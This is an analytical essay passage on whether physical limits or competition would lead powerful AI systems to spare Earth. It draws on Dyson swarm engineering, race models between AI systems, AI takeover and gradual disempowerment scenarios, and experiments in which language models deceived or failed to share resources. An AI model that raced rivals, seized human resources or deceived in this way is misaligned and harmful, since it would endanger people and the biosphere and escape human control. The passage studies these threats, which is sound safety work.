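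The strongest evidence for fast growth is economic. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI is already far cheaper than people at the tasks it can do, such as transcription and routine translation. It also predicts that the first AI able to match people at most work would cost a fraction as much as they do within a year, even if it started out no cheaper. But cheaper AI labor wouldn't shorten the time steel takes to cool or increase the amount of copper in the ground.

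Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output was doubling every six months. They made far more robotic arms, 570,000, but that output was doubling only every eight years. Epoch AI warns that the humanoid trend starts from a tiny base, and its analysis assumes that people still run the factories. Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself from raw materials, so even a one-year doubling time for such factories is speculative.

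### Why a system might start with Earth

A system that expected to run into Earth's limits might go to space early, but it would have an obvious reason to start on Earth, which already has mines, power stations, factories and supply lines. Humans still mine iron in Australia although the asteroids have plenty. Both kinds of mining would be easier for a machine than for people, but the Australian iron would still be closer.

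Earth's gravity is another obstacle. Lifting a kilogram away from Earth takes at least 63 million joules, seven times as much as from Mercury, and real rockets use far more. But a solar panel in constant sunlight near Earth would generate about eight times as much energy as one on the ground. A panel weighing 10 kilograms per square metre could, within a month, generate the minimum energy needed to lift it.

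An AI system also wouldn't have to send much into space. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) treat 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper limit for the mass of a machine that can copy itself there, based on a detailed design from 1980. The minimum energy needed to lift that mass away from Earth is less than humanity uses in two seconds. But the 1980 design would take 500 years to copy itself, so a system that aimed to expand quickly would need a faster machine or much more equipment at the start.

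Either would be easier to build with a strong industry on Earth, which is the best argument for expecting Earth to suffer first. But a system could launch its first equipment while still expanding on Earth. An indifferent system would probably begin with Earth because it is nearby, but that doesn't mean it would need to use up most of the planet before it could leave.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how quickly a civilisation could build a Dyson swarm and use its energy to reach other galaxies. They call their method exploratory engineering: they look for designs that obey known physics and that future engineers could plausibly build. Their swarm consists of mirrors and collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, made from Mercury itself. They make five main assumptions:

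1. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, after all losses.
2. Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
3. A tenth of the available energy goes into lifting material off the planet.
4. It takes five years to turn that material into collectors and place them in orbit.
5. Half of Mercury is suitable for making collectors.

Each new collector sends back power to dig out more material. Under these assumptions, machines finish taking Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years. The finished mirrors could cover a sphere with a surface area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Reaching that area from one square kilometre takes about 55 doublings, so the average doubling takes around seven months.

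If a system first built 1,000 square kilometres of collectors on Earth instead of one, it would save about ten doublings, or six years. At Armstrong and Sandberg's 3.9 kilograms per square metre, those collectors would weigh around four million tonnes, far less than the world's yearly steel production. Lifting them away from Earth would take at least as much energy as humanity now uses in three and a half hours. Even if launching them took a hundred times that much, it would equal about two weeks of humanity's energy use. So in this model a system could get most of the benefit of a head start without stripping the planet.

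The 31-year timeline is hard to believe as an engineering estimate. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticises the plan, and heat is the most serious difficulty. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If that is a tenth of the total energy used, and most of the work happens in four years, the other nine tenths becomes waste heat at a rate of about 1.3 × 10²³ watts. Released at Mercury's surface, this would heat the planet to around 13,000 kelvin, over twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Machines could do much of the processing in orbit, but even 1 percent of the waste heat, if released at the surface, would vaporise the ground they were mining.

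A lighter swarm would take less time to build. Armstrong and Sandberg mention reflective film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which would need only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, not counting the struts. Lifting that material would take about 200 years if Mercury's surface could not exceed 1,000 kelvin and nine tenths of the energy still became heat there. More efficient launchers could greatly shorten this. Physics therefore allows a Dyson swarm, but because of heat, the time needed to build one depends heavily on the design.

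### What a swarm would do to Earth's sunlight

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would lie between Earth and the Sun. Because it would grow exponentially, people might notice little until it was nearly complete. At seven months per doubling, it would go from covering a tenth of the Sun to covering all of it in about two years. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, losing a tenth of its sunlight would cool Earth by 7 or 8 degrees, more than the difference between now and the last ice age.

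Whether Earth then froze completely would depend on where the captured energy went. If a swarm at Mercury's distance turned all of it into heat and radiated it outwards, the swarm would glow at about 630 kelvin. Earth would receive roughly as much power as it does now, but as infrared, so it could stay fairly warm with plants that couldn't photosynthesise. If the system sent much of the energy elsewhere, Earth would be colder, and the biosphere could freeze as Soares describes.

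Solar collectors beyond Earth's orbit would instead warm Earth by sending heat back towards it. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a recent study by Peters found that a complete sphere of solar panels beyond Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 degrees. Peters suggested a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. pv magazine reports that this swarm would cover 22 percent of the sphere, collect 4 percent of the Sun's energy and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

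A real swarm also might not cover most of the Sun. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* lists several unknowns, including how thick the collectors would be and whether anyone could mine the giant planets. But Earth would be in danger well before full coverage unless the builders avoided blocking its sunlight.

### The size of the gap

Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault's $77 uses the share of sunlight that reaches Earth, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is the right figure for the light Earth itself uses, but a hole in the swarm has to be much larger. The Sun is a disk over a hundred times as wide as Earth, and light from every part of it converges on us. At Mercury's distance, the beam that reaches Earth is still about 860 million metres across. Its share of the sphere there is

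π × (4.3 × 10⁸ m)² / 4.2 × 10²² m² ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵,

which is 30,000 times the share in Yudkowsky's comparison.

The hole would also have to follow Earth around the Sun. If the builders instead kept clear a whole band, wide enough for Earth's sunlight all year, its share of the sphere would be the beam's width divided by the sphere's diameter:

8.6 × 10⁸ m / (2 × 5.8 × 10¹⁰ m) ≈ 0.7%.

| What the builders leave open | Share of the Sun's light | Same share of $170 billion |
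|---|---|---|
| Only the light that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| An opening that follows Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| A band that stays clear all year | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

The largest of these figures is probably avoidable. Every free orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so collectors could stay out of the band only if they were light enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold them up. It would be simpler for each collector to turn edge-on whenever it came between Earth and the Sun, which would give up only about the amount in the middle row.

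Nearly all the light that passed through an opening would miss Earth, and collectors further out could catch it. This would bring the loss back towards Yudkowsky's figure but take more material. Collectors slightly beyond Earth's orbit would need about an eighth as much area as the whole inner swarm to catch the light from a permanently clear band, and they would recover less than 1 percent of the Sun's output. The builders could instead close the gap and light Earth with lamps or mirrors, but people would then depend on somebody maintaining them.

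Losing even the full 0.7 percent of the Sun's output would hardly matter to a system whose main goal was to reach other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a Dyson swarm could collect enough energy in six hours to launch fusion-powered probes to every galaxy within their range. Leaving the band open would add less than three minutes, so a slight preference for sparing Earth might be enough. That preference might be too weak in a system that aimed to stay in the Solar System and use all the energy it could get, unless the builders chose one of the smaller openings. The loss would be permanent for such a system, and 0.7 percent of the Sun's output is about 140 billion times what humanity uses now.

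### Computing and the speed of light

If a system mainly wanted to compute, it might get more out of the same energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and today's computers release something like a million times as much or more. A system could therefore double its computing perhaps 20 times without using any more power. Computers that erase almost nothing could in principle do better still.

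This limit makes Earth's surface a poor place for computing in the long run. With the same energy, a machine at 3 kelvin, about the temperature of deep space, could erase nearly a hundred times as many bits as one on Earth's surface. But colder machines need more area to radiate the same heat. A swarm that radiates all the Sun's power would need 16 times the area to halve its temperature, and *Dyson Spheres* (2020) notes that radiation from interstellar space sets a minimum temperature.

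Seth Lloyd, another physicist, calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if all its mass were available as energy for computing. That is so far above the speed of any known machine that this limit gives no practical reason to stop growing.

The speed of light limits how far apart the parts of a system can be and still work closely together. A signal takes 0.04 seconds to travel the length of Earth's diameter, but more than six minutes to cross a swarm as wide as Mercury's orbit. A system whose parts needed to communicate quickly would have a reason to pack them onto one planet. Earth would be convenient at first, but any cold, lifeless body of similar size would also work.

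### Which limits take effect in time

A limit protects life only if it stops industry before living things suffer serious harm. None of the physical limits does this reliably.

| Limit | When life is in serious trouble | When the limit stops further growth |
|---|---|---|
| Space for solar panels | When farms spread beyond deserts, from roughly 15 times present energy use | When panels cover land and sea, at about 840 times |
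| Waste heat from fuel | At about 200 to 1,100 times present energy use | Near the runaway limit, at about 400 to 1,800 times, or later with a sunshade |
| Sunlight for a Dyson swarm | When an inner swarm blocks about a tenth of the Sun | When it blocks all of it |
| Energy needed for computing | No direct effect | Far above any present use |

Waste heat is the limit that comes closest to protecting life, because it makes Earth a bad place for a very large industry. Human energy use could double about ten more times on Earth's surface, while the Sun's output allows 44 doublings. A system that planned to use most of that output would have to move nearly all its industry into space anyway, so it would lose little by moving a few doublings before it had to. If it had some concern for Earth, it could therefore spare the planet once it could build in space. But an indifferent system could still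 use those last doublings on Earth to reach space sooner, and a system that could not yet leave would have nowhere else to grow.

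## Whether competition leaves room for restraint

An AI system with some concern for Earth could spare the planet by moving its industry into space a little early. If this delayed its expansion by a month, it would lose only one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies. But if another system were racing it for those galaxies, the same delay could lose it a large part of its share.

### A race between two systems that both like Earth

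Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have industries of equal size that double every month. When they leave the Solar System, they will divide everything within reach in proportion to the size of their industries. Either can hold back to protect Earth, but doing so would set that system's growth back by a month. Earth survives only if both hold back, because the heat from either industry alone would ruin it. Suppose also that everything within reach is worth 100 points and that each system values a living Earth at 5 points.

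If A and B both hold back, each gets 50 points for resources and 5 for Earth. The galaxies they lose by waiting are worth less than two billionths of a point. If only A holds back, Earth still dies, and B's industry ends up twice as large as A's, so B gets two thirds of everything.

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 50 each | A 67, B 33 |
| **A holds back** | A 33, B 67 | 55 each |

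This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's example of war between people and AI. Both systems race and get 50 each, although each would get 55 if both spared Earth.

A system with no rival would wait a month for Earth's sake if it valued Earth at more than two billionths of a point. If it has a rival that holds back, the system here gains almost 17 points by racing, so it would have to value Earth about 10 billion times as much to wait. Concern for Earth that is more than enough to protect it from a single system may therefore have no effect when two systems compete.

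The result depends on how fast industry grows. If industry doubles every D months, a system that falls one month behind gets a share of

1 / (1 + 2^(1/D)).

| Time in which industry doubles | Share for a system that waits a month | Points it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 48.6% | 1.4 |
| 1 month | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 1 week | 4.7% | 45.3 |

With yearly doubling, two systems that valued Earth at 5 points could both hold back, and neither would gain by being the first to stop. With weekly doubling, a system that delayed by a month would lose nearly everything. Dividing resources by size also favors the smaller system, since in a war the larger one might take them all.

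Quick detection would help a great deal. Suppose industry doubles every month, and if B started to race, A would notice within a week and race too. B could gain at most a week's lead by racing, which would give it 54 points instead of the 55 it gets by holding back.

Christiano has this kind of race in mind when he ranks conflict between AI systems as the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says systems at war might need to develop fast or seize people's resources to win. He thinks a weak system fighting humans might be in much the same position.

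Greenblatt argues in notes for Redwood Research that slight concern is enough, with some exceptions. One is a massive industrial race in which several AI systems fail to coordinate and keeping people alive would take a substantial part of any one system's resources. The last condition is hard to meet, because people in a shelter need far less than a living planet does. A race might therefore destroy most of nature and still leave some people alive.

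Another of Greenblatt's exceptions is an impatient system, one that would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. A race gives even a patient system a reason not to wait. Greenblatt also points out that some AI systems might not want fast growth. But those that did would expand anyway unless somebody fought them or made a deal with them.

### Stars that belong to whoever arrives first

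Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a race among colonists who travel from star to star, build up industry at each and send out "seeds" to settle more. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty star system, so the first to arrive gets it.

Suppose a colony can launch N seeds, and one in A survives the journey. Each colony then founds N/A new ones on average. If this number is above 1 at the frontier, some colonists can spend the surplus on faster travel and still replace themselves. They pull ahead and become the new frontier, and this repeats until N/A falls to 1. A colony at the frontier might then launch a million seeds to found one new colony. Colonists who wanted to enjoy their resources instead would fall behind.

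In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of starting slow projects, so a region could still contain large amounts of unused resources long after the frontier had passed. That might spare a planet like Earth if it lay along the route. It would help less if the race began on that planet, because the colonists would need its mines and factories to get started.

In the model, selection works only over many generations of colonists. *Space races* contrasts this with settlement over very long distances, which involves few generations and uses limited resources, so competition might lead to different behaviour. A patient system could also match its rivals' speed and use its share of the stars for something else once the race was over. But it could not wait until then to spare Earth, because people need the planet to be livable during the race.

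Hanson has also stressed that selection is not inevitable. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says that how our descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on any larger scale.

### Competition between companies

AI systems could also use up what people need without a war or an official takeover. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines software that manages companies better than people do. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and power start to trade mainly with one another, while people enjoy cheap goods and courts find no harm to punish. By the time people realise that the firms no longer serve them, they depend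 on the firms too much to stop them. The firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, because the machines can run without them.

Critch tells the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks keep up with the automated firms, and it ends the same way each time. He thinks that fixing a single AI system or company might therefore achieve little, because a competitor would take its place. He recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against harming people and making competition less intense. The story shows how such a disaster could happen but not how likely it is, and it requires governments to fail for years at something they would badly want to do.

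*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that selection would favour selfish AI systems even if some developers built kind ones. In the paper's example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options and tends to earn more, so other companies copy it. Over many rounds of copying, the law-abiding systems become rare.

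How quickly this happens depends on how much restraint slows a system's growth. Suppose 1 percent of AI systems are unrestrained, and they multiply 10 percent faster per generation than the rest. They would make up half of all systems after about 48 generations and 99 percent after about 96. Forty-eight human generations would take more than a thousand years, but AI systems that produced a new generation every day would reach that point in seven weeks. If restraint slowed growth by only one part in a billion, however, unrestrained systems would need nearly five billion generations to make up half of the total. Selection is therefore a serious threat to sparing Earth while Earth provides most of the systems' resources, but a much weaker one after they have spread through the Solar System.

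Selection also requires variation. Computers can copy a program exactly, so an AI system's goals need not drift as genes do. But exact copying does little to prevent selection while many companies keep designing new systems and customers choose among them.

### Gradual disempowerment and the replies to it

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI system sought power. Economies and governments depend on people, which is partly why they serve people fairly well today. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and wages take about 60 percent. If AI did the work, wages would disappear, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could then use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which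 would make the change harder to reverse.

In the milder version, people stay comfortable while their share of the economy shrinks towards nothing. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Rough arithmetic shows how this might happen. The 1,000 square metres of land that feed one person could instead supply about 33 kilowatts of solar electricity. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity is worth around $14,000 a year before the cost of the panels. Once cheaper land ran out, a person with no wages would have to compete with buyers who could pay almost that much a year for the same plot.

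The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still own the machines. If AI systems don't earn wages, the income from their work goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, copying the systems could drive those wages down to the price of the computing they run on, or governments could tax the wages. The essay also argues that competition probably wouldn't force the owners to give up control, since an owner can let an AI run a business without giving the business away.

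The same essay argues that only a few governments and companies would need to agree on limits. Their leaders would have AI advisers to warn them of the danger, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who broke a promise could expect the others to respond. Its guess is that if developers could reliably make AI do what they wanted, all humans losing power would be about a tenth as likely as a few people seizing nearly all of it, or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

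This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it offers little to most people, who own few machines, and even less to wildlife. The essay suggests that, at worst, leaders could survive a fierce competition in bunkers or as uploads, then claim what they had won. They would keep their power, but Earth might be ruined.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues describe reactions that worsen the decline but none that slow it, as if society would not resist. Historically, people have resisted new technologies, changed them or put them to unexpected uses. He expects the prospect of powerful AI to cause major conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

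Jedlička is surely right that people would react. His objection is strongest while companies still need workers and customers, and can therefore be hurt by strikes and boycotts. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when companies no longer need either. People would therefore have the best chance of preventing this change before most of them had felt its worst effects.

### Could AI systems make better agreements?

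Two AI systems might escape a race by showing each other how they make decisions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains the idea, which goes back to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work. Both players submit programs to act for them, and each program can read the other before acting. The pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

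In the race for the galaxies, each system could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, race." If both submit it, both hold back and get 55 points. If one system changed its program, the other would race, and the system that made the change would get at most 50. So neither has a reason to cheat, even though they play only once and no court could punish them.

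This agreement would fail if the two programs differed by even a comma. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), later designs don't need matching programs, because each cooperates if it can prove that the other will too. But *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that programs expected to betray each other may cooperate, and vice versa, even when each can see exactly how the other works.

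Today's AI systems are also much harder to read than a two-line program. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that even their developers can't fully interpret. A rival would also need to know that the system it was inspecting was the one in charge, and not another hidden elsewhere. More capable systems may overcome these problems, but they may become better at hiding things too. In experiments with games of this kind, language models have both cooperated and used deception.

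Researchers have also tested whether current models can share a resource. In a simulation called GovSim, several AI agents fish the same lake or use the same pasture, and the resource collapses if they take too much. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, and that the others failed mostly because they did not work out the long-term effects of what they took. More capable systems should make that mistake less often. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites related experiments in which better reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models sometimes failed to coordinate even when doing so would not have hurt them.

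*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents write rules for fishing a shared lake as short computer programs and vote on them. In the hardest version, the lake can't support all five. The agents readily proposed rules that would save the group by removing a member but almost never passed them, a familiar kind of failure in human politics. The result is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do, because these agents are far weaker than the systems in the argument and the experimenters could influence how willing they were to make sacrifices.

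Even a perfect agreement between AI systems would protect only what those systems aimed to protect. Two systems that did not aim to preserve any of Earth could agree to divide it, and would then convert it without using up resources in a war.

A powerful AI may also have no rival to make an agreement with. Soares told Christiano that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If so, that AI would no longer have to weigh a slight concern for Earth against the need to win, but the outcome would depend entirely on its goals. It might also have been racing against rivals until it won.

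### Ozone, whales and cod

Human rivals have sometimes agreed to stop damaging a shared resource. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, many of them used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries have since phased out nearly 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

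Several things made this easier than most environmental problems. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing customers, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Cheating was also hard to hide. When emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose after 2012, air monitoring stations detected the increase, researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

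Whaling countries were much slower to show restraint. The International Whaling Commission began to limit catches in the 1940s, but for years it set one total for the whole Antarctic and let fleets compete to fill it, which gave each country a reason to build faster ships. Soviet fleets also secretly killed around 180,000 whales. In 1982 the commission voted to pause commercial whaling, and the pause began a few years later. By then so few whales remained, and substitutes for whale oil were so cheap, that most countries gave up little by stopping. The pause helped some species recover. Norway objected to it and later resumed commercial hunting, while Japan continued under permits for scientific research and left the commission in 2019.

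Ending competition for a resource may not be enough to protect it. Trawlers from many countries caught about 800,000 tonnes of cod off Newfoundland in 1968. In 1977 Canada took control of the sea out to 200 nautical miles, which covered most of the fishing grounds, and sharply restricted foreign fleets. But government scientists overestimated how many fish were left, partly because modern trawlers could still find dense shoals as the population shrank. Ministers were also reluctant to cut catches that whole towns depended on. When Canada closed the fishery in 1992, about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The cod had fallen to around 1 percent of their former numbers, and more than 30 years later they had not fully recovered.

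A race between AI systems would resemble the ozone case in some ways. There might be only a few competitors, and an industry big enough to heat the planet would be easy to see from orbit. Space could substitute for Earth once the systems could build there. But an AI system that fell a month behind might never catch up, whereas a chemical company that lost a year's sales to a cheat could win its customers back. Governments in the ozone case also had time to negotiate, measure and punish. And the stars, unlike the whales, would not become less valuable as the race went on.

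### The present race to build data centres

Companies already compete to build the large data centres that train and run AI. The International Energy Agency estimated in its 2025 report *Energy and AI* that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total, and that their use had been growing by about 12 percent a year. At that rate they would have used around 465 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 53 gigawatts, or about 0.3 percent of the world's energy supply. The agency projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an amount that solar panels covering roughly twice the area of Greater London could supply.

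Data centres are far from reaching the planet's limits, but each one needs its electricity and cooling in one place, which can strain the local grid or water supply. A pause in Texas in August 2026 is a recent example of a local limit.

People decide to build these data centres to serve customers and keep up with other companies. The growth in electricity use is therefore evidence of competitive pressure, not of AI systems' goals. It is also a small-scale test of restraint, since a company limited in one place can often build elsewhere, and a region that sets limits alone may lose the investment to its neighbours.
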